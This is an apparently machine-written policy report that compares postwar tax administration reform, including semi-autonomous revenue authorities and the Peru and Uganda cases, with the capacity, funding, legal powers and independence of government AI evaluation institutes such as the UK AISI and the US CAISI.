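# What tax administration reform teaches about building government capacity to scrutinize frontier AI

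## What is being compared, and why look to tax offices?

Tax offices and the government bodies that test advanced AI models share a basic problem. They have to check what a firm says about itself, but the firm knows far more about the matter than they do and gains if some of what it knows stays hidden. A company's tax return is one such statement, and an AI developer's assurance that its new model will not help an amateur make a dangerous virus is another.

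Governments have worked on the tax version for generations, and since the 1940s they have repeatedly rebuilt their tax administrations, often with foreign advice and money. The AI version is new. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) recounts how the British prime minister Rishi Sunak announced an AI evaluation institute in November 2023. This is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The idea came out of a Downing Street meeting earlier that year between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the firms that the institute would have to examine. The institute examines frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) that developers build on them.

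Both histories are about state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, as distinct from its legal right to do so. A parliament can pass a tax on company profits quickly, but the tax office needs accountants, records, computers and some years of practice to find those profits.

### What a tax administration does

A tax office's work runs in a cycle. The office registers people and firms so that it knows who should pay. Taxpayers file returns stating their income or sales, and in many countries they also calculate their own bill. Officials compare the returns with other information they have and pick some for audit, an examination of the books behind the figures. The office then collects what is owed by sending reminders, arranging instalments and, if necessary, taking money from a bank account or seizing property. A taxpayer who disagrees can appeal, usually to the office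 itself and then to a tribunal or court.

*Harnessing AI and data for tax administration*, an International Growth Centre guide by Mittra, Siwale and colleagues, defines tax capacity as the ability to collect taxes at reasonable administrative cost, with limited distortion of the economy and little effect on the distribution of income. Under this definition, an office that raises a lot of revenue by heavily taxing the few firms it can find has less capacity than its receipts suggest.

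Audit is the stage closest to AI evaluation. Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo set out the standard economic model of tax evasion in 1972. In a simple version, a firm hides income on which it owes tax T. The tax office finds the income with probability p, and the firm then pays T plus a penalty of f times T. Otherwise the firm keeps T. Compared with declaring the income, hiding it brings an expected gain of (1 − p)T − pfT, which is positive whenever p(1 + f) is less than 1. If the penalty equals the tax (f = 1), a firm that cares only about money will hide the income unless the chance of detection is above one half, and no tax office audits close to half of its taxpayers.

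Most people pay anyway, in large part because of third-party reporting, which requires someone else, such as an employer or a bank, to send the tax agency information about the taxpayer. For wages, this pushes p close to 1 without any audit. It does much less for a multinational company's profits, because no outsider holds the true figure. The agency's own specialists have to work it out from records the company keeps.

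A tax office also needs people who can use the information it holds. Under a value added tax, each sale between two businesses should appear twice in the office's files, once in the seller's return and once in the buyer's. Mittra and his co-authors cite an analysis of Ugandan returns by Almunia and others, who compared the two entries month by month for each pair of firms. The values differed in 79% of cases, and the Ugandan tax authority had not noticed, although it had both numbers.

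### Reform since the war

Foreign advisers led the first postwar reforms. In 1949 the American economist Carl Shoup took a mission to occupied Japan, and his report reshaped the country's tax system. To address the problem of checking returns, it proposed letting taxpayers who kept proper books file a special "blue return", which gave them deductions and some protection against officials who replaced their figures with estimates. Nicholas Kaldor, a Cambridge economist, advised India in 1956 and later several other governments. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) opened its Fiscal Affairs Department in 1964 and made such advice a permanent service. These advisers mostly redesigned taxes and paid less attention to the offices that would collect them.

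That changed with the debt crises of the 1980s, when governments needed revenue quickly and the IMF and the World Bank turned their attention to the tax offices themselves. One reform was the semi-autonomous revenue authority (SARA), a tax agency outside the finance ministry's line of command, usually with its own board, budget rules and pay scale. Ghana moved toward this model in the mid-1980s, Peru and Uganda in 1991, Kenya in 1995 and South Africa in 1997. Scholars still dispute the results. Another reform was the large taxpayer office, a unit whose specialist staff handle all the tax affairs of the biggest firms. The argument for it was that in many countries a few hundred or a few thousand firms pay more than half of all tax.

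Digitisation came next and is still going on. Returns moved online, and many governments made shops install electronic fiscal devices, tills that report each sale to the tax office. Mittra and colleagues note that in most countries with such devices, firms found ways around them. Tanzania has linked the till data to its taxpayer records so that officers can compare customers' receipts with sellers' invoices. In 2015, Senegal's tax administration and a group of researchers created a unit of six data scientists to digitise paper files and choose audits better. In the International Growth Centre's survey of Commonwealth tax authorities, 27% of respondents had a specialist team for AI or big data.

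Standard assessments began in the same period. Since 2015, countries have been able to invite assessors to grade their tax administration from A to D on a fixed list of indicators, using the Tax Administration Diagnostic Assessment Tool (TADAT). Before that, a minister who wanted to know whether a reform had worked looked mainly at tax collected as a share of GDP, which depends on harvests, oil prices and tax rates as well as on how well the tax office works.

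### What an AI evaluation institute does with one model

The most useful time to examine a model is before release, when the developer can still change it. Testing by outsiders at this stage is called pre-deployment testing. But an unreleased model is on its developer's computers, so outsiders can test it only if the developer gives them access. In a June debate in the House of Lords, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a British minister said that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was one of only a handful of organisations with early access to Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's models.

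AISI got that access by agreement and relies on developers' goodwill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. In terms of the evasion model, the legal penalty f is zero, so a developer gains from concealment at any p below 1 unless it has non-legal reasons to be open, such as protecting its reputation or wanting to find flaws before criminals do.

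Examiners need no permission to test open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, but they can normally get access only once the public has it too. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro this way in April 2026, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Staff then test the model by giving it tasks that stand in for the harm they worry about, such as breaking into a simulated computer network or planning a step in the production of a weapon. They also try to talk the model out of its safeguards, as an attacker would. A low score can be misleading because a model's performance depends on its scaffolding, the software around it that supplies tools and breaks up the work. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, evaluators have to experiment until they find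 the set-up that brings out the model's best work. They then read hundreds of pages of its written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty.

AI examiners are testing models while still developing their methods, whereas tax auditors work from accounting rules that courts and professional bodies have refined over many decades. NIST took public comments on a first draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* until the end of March 2026. In November it opened a consultation on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which runs until 22 February 2027. (Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using a model; SI, for "super intelligence", is the US government's new term for AI.)

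The testers report their findings first to the developer, which can fix the vulnerabilities. Some findings also appear in the system card, the document that a developer publishes with a new model. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, and none from CAISI. This is decent evidence that AISI's work reaches the people who can act on it, but weaker evidence about CAISI, because a developer may have used CAISI's findings without crediting them.

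AISI also sends findings to ministers. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham read to MPs from a letter AISI had sent him the day before, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). AISI warned in the letter that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. Burnham promised to publish the letter that afternoon.

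Whether to publish an assessment is a separate decision, and governments handle it differently. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), AISI's April 2026 assessment of Mythos showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses, and it drew interest from other governments. Transformer reports that in June the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. NIST's website has a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the halt either came later or did not cover every model.

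AISI and CAISI have no equivalent of the tax office's later stages of billing, collection and appeal, because developers do not have to act on what the examiners find.

### The institutes side by side

The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and testing is one part of that job. The European Commission set up the office in 2024.

| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) | EU AI Office |
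|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | November 2023, as the AI Safety Institute | 2023, as the AI Safety Institute; new name and mandate in June 2025 | 2024 |
| Place in government | Directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Centre within NIST, in the Commerce Department | Part of the European Commission's digital directorate |
| Legal powers | None to compel access | None to compel access | Can demand information, test models and seek fines |
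| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations | Less than a third of AISI's | More than 125 in 2025, many of them lawyers and policy staff |
| Budget | £66 million a year | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million from a loan in fiscal 2026 | Part of the Commission's budget |

The American and British bodies began with the same name, but their purposes have diverged. Britain's AISI is a research organisation that tests models, studies how to make them safer and gives out grants. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the tasks of its American counterpart, CAISI, starting with serving as industry's main point of contact in the US government. CAISI is also meant to make voluntary agreements with developers, run unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, assess foreign models, and defend American firms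 against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. A tax office that also had to represent its largest taxpayers in foreign capitals would find it harder to audit them.

That page's title is the centre's new name, which was in use by October 2026. The name matches an executive order of 29 September that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaced the term "artificial intelligence". Most of the literature still uses the name CAISI.

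On paper, CAISI is still part of NIST, but its lines of command may have changed. An Associated Press story of 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department, but also says that the head of its "parent institute" is its acting director. That institute is NIST, whose director, Arvind Raman, took over the centre in July, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. When the centre took its present form in June 2025, NIST (2025) told its advisers that it would continue to operate within NIST, and the consultation of 24 November 2026 still went out under the name "NIST CAISSI". Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that three senior CAISI officials would work under two White House officials, and the Associated Press heard in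 November that the centre's staff had been asked to report there informally.

Published comparisons of the British and American budgets also seem to disagree. The Associated Press puts CAISI's funding at about one-eighth of that of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), while Transformer gives AISI almost six times CAISI's funding. The difference is whether a loan is counted. Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal year 2026. CAISI also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal government technology. Spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, the loan adds about $5 million a year. AISI gives its own funding as £66 million a year, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. That is 5.7 times CAISI's annual funding with the loan and 8.6 times without it. The loan period ended with fiscal 2026 on 30 September, so one-eighth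 is the better guide to late 2026.

Even that may understate the gap. AISI separately lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power, and in October HM Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The table leaves out the £120 million because the announcement gives it as a single sum, not a yearly budget.

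How much would be enough? IFP went through the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigns to CAISI and priced them. A "limited" centre, able to run basic evaluations of new models and write baseline standards, would cost $26 million a year. An "equipped" centre that could do everything on the list would cost at least $84 million. The four main lines of work come to $52 million of this:

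- $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards;
- $13.7 million to run them and keep watch on the field;
- $10.2 million to spread the findings, work on international standards and deal with industry;
- $3.5 million to bring experts into government.

Support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing make up the rest.

These figures come from IFP, which advocates expanding CAISI. Its $84 million estimate is close to AISI's budget, but that is weaker confirmation than it looks because IFP used AISI's staffing as one of its benchmarks. The estimate may even be low on computing, for which it allows 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or under $6 million. IFP's figure of about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads, is harder to dispute. At that rate, $10 million pays for 28 people and leaves almost nothing for the computing needed to run a model.

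Most of the sums under discussion in Washington are near the bottom of IFP's range. The President's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $27 million for CAISI. According to Transformer, a bill that went through a House committee in June would authorise $20 million, less than the limited version would cost, while a draft of a larger bill included $100 million.

### What the comparison can establish

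An examiner who wants to see a frontier model before its release depends on the firm that made it, much as a tax auditor depends on a company's own books. The Associated Press story uses car safety as its comparison. Government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the results and prescribe standards, but they can buy the cars they test without relying on the manufacturer for access. Tax reformers also spent decades on questions that legislators are now asking about AI. The House bill calls for a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST, perhaps as a standalone agency inside the Commerce Department, and dozens of governments have considered the same question about their tax offices.

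The comparison has limits. A tax audit examines a year that is over and can take several more to finish, while an AI evaluation tries to forecast what people will do with a model that may come out within weeks. A tax office brings in money, which gives the finance minister a continuing reason to fund it, whereas an AI evaluation institute only costs money. But AI examiners can run the model themselves and watch what it does, which no auditor can do with a company. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, the Associated Press reported, while large taxpayers seldom lobby for more auditors. OpenAI may want a competent examiner, or it may expect a friendly one, and the tax record includes cases relevant to both possibilities.

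Existing work on tax and AI, including Mittra and colleagues' guide, covers how tax offices can use AI to find evaders and answer taxpayers' questions. The comparison between tax reform and AI evaluation is this report's own and does not rest on earlier work that has tested it.

This kind of comparison is good for tracing mechanisms. Suppose a finance ministry exempts its tax agency from civil service pay rules, the agency hires good people, and a later minister who dislikes their audits withdraws the exemption. We can examine each causal link and ask whether the same links exist at AISI or CAISI. If they do, the warning applies, regardless of how many countries went through it.

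If six in ten revenue authorities had raised more tax after leaving the ministry, that would not give a newly independent CAISI a 60% chance of doing well. Governments did not adopt these reforms at random. They often adopted them in a fiscal crisis, under a leader who wanted the money, and along with new taxes and new computers, so even within tax it is hard to isolate the effect of any one change. There are also too few cases in AI to check a success rate against, since AISI is three years old and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries.

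## Does taking the agency out of the ministry improve results?

Tax agencies called "semi-autonomous" can be very different from one another. Maureen Kidd and William Crandall, who surveyed revenue authorities for the IMF in 2006, defined a semi-autonomous revenue authority (SARA) as a revenue body with more autonomy than a normal department in a ministry. Autonomy in this sense is a matter of degree, and it covers several separate powers, so a government can hand over only some of them.

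An ordinary tax department is legally part of the finance ministry, and the minister can reorganise it by instruction. A SARA usually has its own statute, which only parliament can change, and it can sign contracts and own property in its own name. Many SARAs have a board that approves plans and supervises management, although a board changes little if ministry officials fill most of its seats. Someone outside the agency appoints its head, but who can dismiss that person, and on what grounds, often matters more.

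A SARA's money may come from an annual vote, as it does for any department, or from a fixed share of tax revenue. Kenya's law, for example, allows its authority up to 2% of the revenue it expects to collect. A fixed share protects the agency from a minister who wants to cut its budget, but the agency's income falls whenever the economy does. Most SARAs also set their own rules for hiring, firing and pay.

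Statistical studies mostly ignore these differences. *Semi-Autonomous Revenue Authorities in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Dom 2018) counts a tax administration as semi-autonomous if it is formally outside the ministry, has independent legal status and handles both taxes and customs. An agency whose head the president can dismiss at will therefore counts the same as one whose head has a protected term.

### Why separation might help

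According to the best-known theory, more people pay tax when politicians give up day-to-day control of the tax agency, because the government's promise to apply the law evenly becomes believable. A government makes that promise to get firms to register and declare their income. Once they have registered, it has reasons to break the promise, for instance by letting allies off or sending auditors to its opponents. Firms foresee this and don't register. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem in 1977, and their analysis became a standard argument for independent central banks. Robert Taliercio applied it to tax agencies in 2004.

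Autonomy can lead more firms to declare their income if it lowers the risk that officials will demand more money from them afterwards. Suppose a firm owes 100 in tax (the numbers here are invented). If it hides its income, officials have a 30% chance of finding out, in which case the firm pays the 100 plus a penalty of 300. Hiding therefore costs 120 on average, so the firm would do better to declare and pay 100. But if declaring also carries a 50% risk that an official with political instructions will come back and extract another 60, it costs 130 on average, and the firm hides its income. If autonomy cuts that risk to 20%, declaring costs 112 on average and the firm declares, even though the tax rate and the chance of detection are the same.

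The result depends on what the firm believes, so a new statute that nobody trusts leaves the risk at 50%. Some scholars doubt that a SARA can ever be independent enough to convince taxpayers. Dom's longer 2017 working paper, which has the same title, cites case studies from Latin America and Uganda that suggest the degree of autonomy does matter.

Autonomy may also improve results through management. Low civil service pay pushes able people into private firms and leaves those who stay open to bribes. An agency with its own personnel rules can raise pay to reduce both problems. If it keeps a share of what it collects, it also has a direct reason to collect more. None of this requires taxpayers to believe a promise. It doesn't strictly require a separate agency either, since a government could relax the pay rules for a tax department within the ministry.

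Even where revenue rose after a SARA opened, autonomy may not have been the cause. Governments often introduced taxpayer identification numbers and merged tax with customs at about the same time, and either change could raise revenue without taking the agency out of the ministry. Defenders of SARAs argue that separation made these other changes possible. Kidd and Crandall's survey gives this some support, because besides raising revenue, revenue administrations cited the need for a catalyst for broader change as a reason for the reform. But the IMF concluded from later experience, in 2011, that the disruption of setting up a new authority had often delayed reform of the core work.

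Autonomy can also fail for political reasons. Governments use tax favours to reward their supporters, so a finance minister who loses control of them has a motive to undermine the new agency, as one account of Uganda's authority describes. Odd-Helge Fjeldstad and Mick Moore pointed out in 2008 that an "autonomous" agency may in practice answer to one person, often the president. In that case, the power to tax has moved to a different politician, and taxpayers have no more reason than before to expect equal treatment.

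### What the estimates show

Early reviews were enthusiastic. In 2000, Glenn Jenkins and colleagues called the worldwide experience "impressive" and put the revenue gains at 4 to 10%. Formal estimates came later, and they conflict. The two most recent are in *What we hoped for and what we achieved* (Jeppesen, 2021) and *A Panel Data Analysis of Tax Revenue Productivity* (Chilima, 2025).

| Study | Where | Method | Result |
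|---|---|---|---|
| Von Haldenwang and colleagues (2014) | Peruvian municipalities | Fixed effects | Municipalities with a SARA collect more |
| Ahlerup and colleagues (2015) | Sub-Saharan Africa | Fixed effects | Up 1.5% of GDP in the first two years, fading later |
| Ebeke and colleagues (2016) | Sub-Saharan Africa | Synthetic control | Higher revenue on average |
| Sarr (2016) | Developing countries | Synthetic control | Effects differ widely between countries |
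| Dom (2018) | 46 sub-Saharan countries, 1980–2015 | Fixed effects and other models, allowing for past revenue | No robust effect |
| Jeppesen (2021) | Sub-Saharan Africa | Average effect of introducing a SARA | Direct tax up, total tax unchanged |
| Chilima (2025) | 30 countries, 1980–2016 | Before and after the reform | Revenue grows faster relative to GDP |

A fixed-effects model compares each country with its own past and removes changes that hit every country in the same year. Simply comparing countries with and without SARAs would overstate the reform's effect, because the African countries that adopted them were already collecting more tax than the others before the first SARAs appeared around 1990. In a synthetic control study, the researcher builds a weighted mix of countries without the reform whose revenue tracked the reforming country's before the reform, and takes any later gap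 between the two as the effect.

The Peruvian study has a cleaner setting than the others because all the municipalities share one national economy and one set of tax laws. But a mayor who creates a tax agency probably cares more about revenue than one who doesn't, and may be doing other things to raise it.

### The dip before the reform

Dom attributes most of the disagreement to governments' tendency to create SARAs after revenue has fallen. For example, a country might collect 12% of GDP in tax every year until the price of its main export collapses, then only 10% for the next two years. The government needs money, so it sets up a SARA. The export price then recovers, and revenue returns to 12%.

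Comparing the two years before the reform with the two years after it shows a gain of 2% of GDP, none of which the SARA caused. A longer baseline reduces the error but does not remove it. Revenue averaged 11.6% of GDP over the ten years before the reform (eight at 12% and two at 10%), so the false gain is still 0.4 points. A comparison group helps only if it suffered the same shock. If the neighbours stayed at 12% throughout, the reformer still seems to have gained 2 points on them.

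Real revenue followed a milder version of this pattern. Dom lined up the African adopters by the year their SARA began work and found that their average tax-to-GDP ratio dropped temporarily about four years beforehand. Dom thinks it more likely that the shortfall prompted the reform than that taxpayers paid less because they expected disruption, since the dip was temporary and few taxpayers could have known when a SARA would open. In Ethiopia, revenue problems set off the changes that led to the new authority.

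The remedy is to take last year's revenue into account. In simplified form, Dom estimates

log(tax ratio this year) = β × SARA + γ × log(tax ratio last year) + country effect + year effect.

SARA is 1 if the agency is operating and 0 if not. The coefficient β then measures how much revenue the agency adds beyond what the previous year's revenue would predict, so it no longer includes an ordinary recovery. Of the 46 countries, 21 set up a SARA during the period. Without controlling for the previous year's revenue, Dom estimates that a SARA raises tax collection by about 9.4%, or some 1.4% of GDP at the sample's average tax-to-GDP ratio of 14.5%. With that control, the estimate falls to 1.1%, with a standard error of 1.9%, and is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

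The drop from 9.4% to 1.1% overstates the correction, however, because 1.1% is only the first-year effect. Dom's γ is 0.78, so most of any gain carries over into the next year, and the next year's gain adds to it. The long-run effect is β / (1 − γ), or 0.011 / 0.22, which is 5%. The uncertainty grows in the same proportion. The 95% range runs from a loss of about 11% to a gain of about 24%, so the data cannot rule out a large gain.

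Dom's other main model, which estimates a separate effect for each country and then averages them, is better evidence against a large average benefit. Its estimate of the first-year effect is 1.0%, with much less persistence, so the long-run effect is only 1.4%, within a range of roughly −3% to +6%. However, a diagnostic test showed that the model didn't fully account for shocks common to several countries.

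A third approach is to study SARAs that were created for reasons unrelated to revenue. Britain promoted them as a donor and France did not, so Dom used the two countries' shares of aid to predict which governments would adopt one. The estimated effect is a fall in revenue of about 6%, but the range runs from a third less revenue to a third more, which is too wide for the estimate to be relied on. The 2017 working paper also found no effect on corruption, revenue volatility or tax effort, which is revenue compared with what a country's economic structure would predict.

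Chilima's positive result could have the same problem. Buoyancy, the percentage by which revenue grows when GDP grows by 1%, rose from 0.979 before the reform to 1.125 after it. That increase would be valuable if SARAs caused it. By the time its economy had doubled, a country that started out collecting 12% of GDP would be collecting 11.8% at the old buoyancy and 13.1% at the new one. But if revenue dips before the reform while GDP is growing, the dip lowers buoyancy before the reform and the recovery raises it afterwards. Buoyancy also rises when a government raises tax rates or introduces a new tax, and value added tax was spreading across Africa in the same decades. Chilima found the strongest gains in sub-Saharan Africa, where Dom found no robust effect, so the two studies' results probably differ because of their methods rather than the regions they covered.

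### Which tax, which date, which agency

Jeppesen's and Dom's results are more consistent than they first appear. Jeppesen finds that SARAs raise direct taxes, those on income and profits, but finds no effect on indirect taxes, such as sales taxes, or on total revenue. In Dom's first model with past revenue, direct taxes also rise, by 5.8%. If direct taxes bring in a third of all revenue, that adds less than 2% to the total, too little to detect in Dom's data. The gain disappears in the model that estimates each country separately. Still, it is the most relevant result here for scrutinizing AI, because taxing profits depends more on expert examination than collecting duty on a container does.

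Researchers also disagree about which countries had a SARA, and when. Ghana had three separate bodies in the late 1980s, took them back into the ministry in 1991, and merged them into a single authority only in 2009, but some studies treat it as having had a SARA continuously since the late 1980s. Swaziland passed its law in 2008 but opened the agency in 2011, so a researcher who dates the reform from the law attributes three years of the old department's work to the new agency. These errors do not seem to explain the main disagreement, because Dom got the same null result using Ahlerup and colleagues' dates.

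None of the estimates shows whether good and bad SARAs are cancelling each other out, though Sarr's widely varying results suggest that they might be. Dom complains that the synthetic control studies in general don't report how well the artificial comparison country matched the real one before the reform, so readers cannot tell a true difference from a poor match. Properly testing for this cancelling out would take data on the powers each agency had, in law and in practice, and Dom found that no such data existed. Chilima argues that SARAs do better when they have more insulation from politics and more freedom for managers. The evidence for this is that gains were larger in Africa, where SARAs typically have more autonomy, but Africa also differs from other regions in many other ways.

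These regressions measure the effect of the whole package of reforms, which on average has not clearly raised total revenue. They don't show whether a legislator should give a tax agency a board, a protected head or a guaranteed share of revenue.

### Moving CAISI out of NIST

Members of Congress have been considering a similar package for CAISI. The proposal that has gone furthest is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee advanced on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would keep the centre in NIST. It would allow, but not require, the Commerce Secretary to study whether to transfer the centre elsewhere in the department or make it a separate agency there. By mid-September, the full House had not taken up any of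 the 11 AI bills that committees had cleared over the summer (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

A larger draft, the Great American AI Act, would take the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The centre would license the private organisations that audit AI developers. The entries below for this draft come mainly from a summary by the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, one of the two members who drafted it.

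| | CAISI now | House committee bill | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No statute of its own | Statute that expires after five years | Statute |
| Place | NIST | NIST | Commerce Department, outside NIST |
| Head | NIST's director, acting | Commerce Secretary appoints | Commerce Secretary appoints |
| Money | $10 million, by annual vote | Up to $20 million a year, by annual vote | Up to $100 million a year for three years, plus fees |
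| Pay | Set under NIST's rules | Up to 15 experts outside the normal scale | Experts above the normal scale |

Some lawmakers have discussed a bigger move, to the Department of Energy, War or State. According to Transformer, they reason that the Commerce Department's purpose of promoting economic growth could conflict with finding dangers in a leading industry's products. But the newest bills, three proposals under consideration in early December, would all put a new regulator in Commerce (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

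The committee bill would give CAISI some of a SARA's autonomy. A hostile Secretary could not simply abolish it, and it would have a little freedom over pay. The bill includes no board, no fixed term for the director and no limit on the reasons for dismissal. The director would decide whether to publish an evaluation, but would need a developer's consent to publish that developer's own information. The Secretary's power to replace the director weakens that discretion. The larger draft adds more money and a second source of income, but the Secretary would still choose the head.

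Recent interference with CAISI has come from above the Commerce Department. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the centre's director. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July. Reuters relayed a report that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited two White House officials in the spring to manage the centre jointly. They were Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and three of the centre's senior staff were due to report to them. A White House official said this was because coordination with the department had been poor and the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the decisions.

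Moving the centre from NIST to another part of Commerce would remove a layer of management that does not appear to have caused the trouble and might even serve as a buffer. The shift toward the White House is closer to what Fjeldstad and Moore described, an agency that leaves its ministry's control and ends up answering to the president. That shift could have both of the effects described in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), where critics fear that officials will alter or mute findings to suit the industry and others think that being close to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money.

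Taliercio's argument does apply to one part of the committee bill. Developers hand over information voluntarily, and they will hand over less if they expect a regulator to use it against them. The bill would exempt what they share from freedom of information requests and forbid any federal, state or local government to use it to regulate the developer's related activities. This is the kind of legal commitment that is meant to encourage taxpayers to come forward. But if the centre's examiners learned from a developer's files that a model was dangerous, no regulator could act on those files. The promise would also lapse with the statute after five years, which a cautious developer would take into account.

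The fees that auditors and large developers pay in the larger draft resemble a SARA's fixed share of revenue. But a tax agency that keeps a percentage of revenue earns more when it examines taxpayers more effectively, while the centre earns nothing extra by finding a flaw. The centre also depends partly on the firms it oversees.

The tax estimates alone give no reason to expect that moving CAISI would improve its evaluations. The drawbacks are easier to predict. If setting up a revenue authority could delay the core work of a large tax department, a move would seriously disrupt a centre with less than a third of AISI's staff, and developers would keep releasing models while it reorganised.

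The pre-reform dip could also mislead anyone who later judges such a move. CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in June and has had no permanent director since July. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that Congress might suddenly want to strengthen the centre once "some scary thing happens". A crisis is also when an agency's performance is likely to look worst. Suppose Congress moves CAISI in 2027, and the centre fills the director's post and starts publishing again. The move would look like a success compared with late 2026, even if the centre had only returned to where it was in early 2026.

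AISI is a useful test case because it has almost none of a SARA's formal protection. It is a directorate of a ministry, with no statute of its own, and the government could reorganise it without a vote in Parliament. Its main freedom is that it can pay technical staff more than ordinary civil service rates. Yet developers credit it with finding flaws in their models, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre and shares its findings with regulators. Its closeness to government seems to help. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, became its interim director.

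CAISI has a formal position similar to AISI's but much less influence. It appears to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable days before its parent, the Commerce Department, blocked them, but according to Transformer the results had little bearing on the decision. Both bodies sit inside ministries and neither can compel a developer, so their position in government cannot explain the difference. AISI has far more money and staff, and ministers who want to hear from it. A later minister could ignore AISI, cut its budget or keep its findings private, and it has no statute or board to make that harder.

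## What happens when political backing goes?

Peru, Uganda and South Africa each gave a tax agency a founding statute, its own hiring rules and a legal existence outside the ministry, all of which AISI lacks. Each agency did well while a president or finance minister supported it and declined when that support ended. The people who damaged the agencies mostly used powers that the law gave them.

### Peru

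When Alberto Fujimori became president in July 1990, Peru's tax revenue had fallen in five years from roughly 14% of GDP to about half that. Hyperinflation was one cause. If prices rise by 30% a month, a tax that a firm pays two months after the sale has lost about 40% of its value. The tax agency, SUNAT, was also weak. It had been autonomous on paper since 1988, but its staff earned very little and many took bribes.

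In 1991 Fujimori put Manuel Estela, an economist from the central bank, in charge of the tax agency. Its roughly 3,000 employees could leave with a payment or sit an exam to keep their jobs, and about two thirds left. Estela hired young graduates on much better pay, and inspectors began to close shops that didn't give receipts. In a 1998 study of the reform, Francisco Durand and Rosemary Thorp attributed much of its early success to Fujimori's personal backing. Closing shops and replacing most of the staff earned Estela enemies quickly, but they could not get the president to overrule him. By 1997 revenue was back at about 14% of GDP, although the end of hyperinflation would have raised it considerably even without reform.

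SUNAT kept a share of the taxes it collected, which gave it some protection from politically motivated budget cuts, but the president appointed its head for no fixed term and could replace him without giving a reason. Estela left in 1992, and Durand and Thorp already saw the reform losing momentum when they wrote. In the later Fujimori years, the government used tax audits against critics and protected its friends. Investigators later found the "RUC sensible" (the RUC is the Peruvian taxpayer number), a list of well-connected taxpayers who got special treatment.

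Revenue dropped to about 12% of GDP in 2000. Recession and new exemptions explain part of the fall, and it is hard to say how much of the rest came from a weaker agency. Fujimori fled the country that November. His successors changed SUNAT's leadership and merged customs into it in 2002, but revenue did not pass its 1997 level until about 2006, helped by high metal prices.

### Uganda

Uganda was collecting about 7% of GDP in tax when the Uganda Revenue Authority opened in September 1991. The authority's first head, Edward Larbi-Siaw, came from Ghana, which had reformed its tax offices a few years earlier. He had no relatives or party in Uganda expecting favours. President Yoweri Museveni, who needed money to rebuild the country after a civil war, supported him. By 1997 tax revenue had reached about 12% of GDP.

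It then stayed there for years. Ole Therkildsen's 2004 study traces how the authority gradually lost its autonomy. Politicians intervened, the finance ministry regained influence, and the high salaries of the early years lost their value. In 2005 Odd-Helge Fjeldstad examined why corruption had returned even though the authority kept dismissing people for it. Officials belonged to networks based on kinship and favours, and these networks survived when a member was dismissed.

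Under Ugandan law, the finance minister appointed the commissioner general of the Uganda Revenue Authority, and a board supervised the authority. In practice, President Museveni decided who held the post and for how long, so the formal grounds for removal had little effect. Judge Julia Sebutinde led a long inquiry into corruption at the authority, but the inquiry's other members disowned the report and a court set it aside.

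The recovery started in 2004, when Museveni appointed Allen Kagina, who had worked at the authority for years. She reorganised its departments, made staff reapply for their jobs, and stayed for ten years, which gave the changes time to settle. The authority's reputation improved, but revenue changed much less and was still around 12 or 13% of GDP when she left in 2014. Kagina's reforms depended on the president's confidence, just as Larbi-Siaw's had. In 2020 Museveni replaced her successor, Doris Akol, without having to change any law.

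### South Africa

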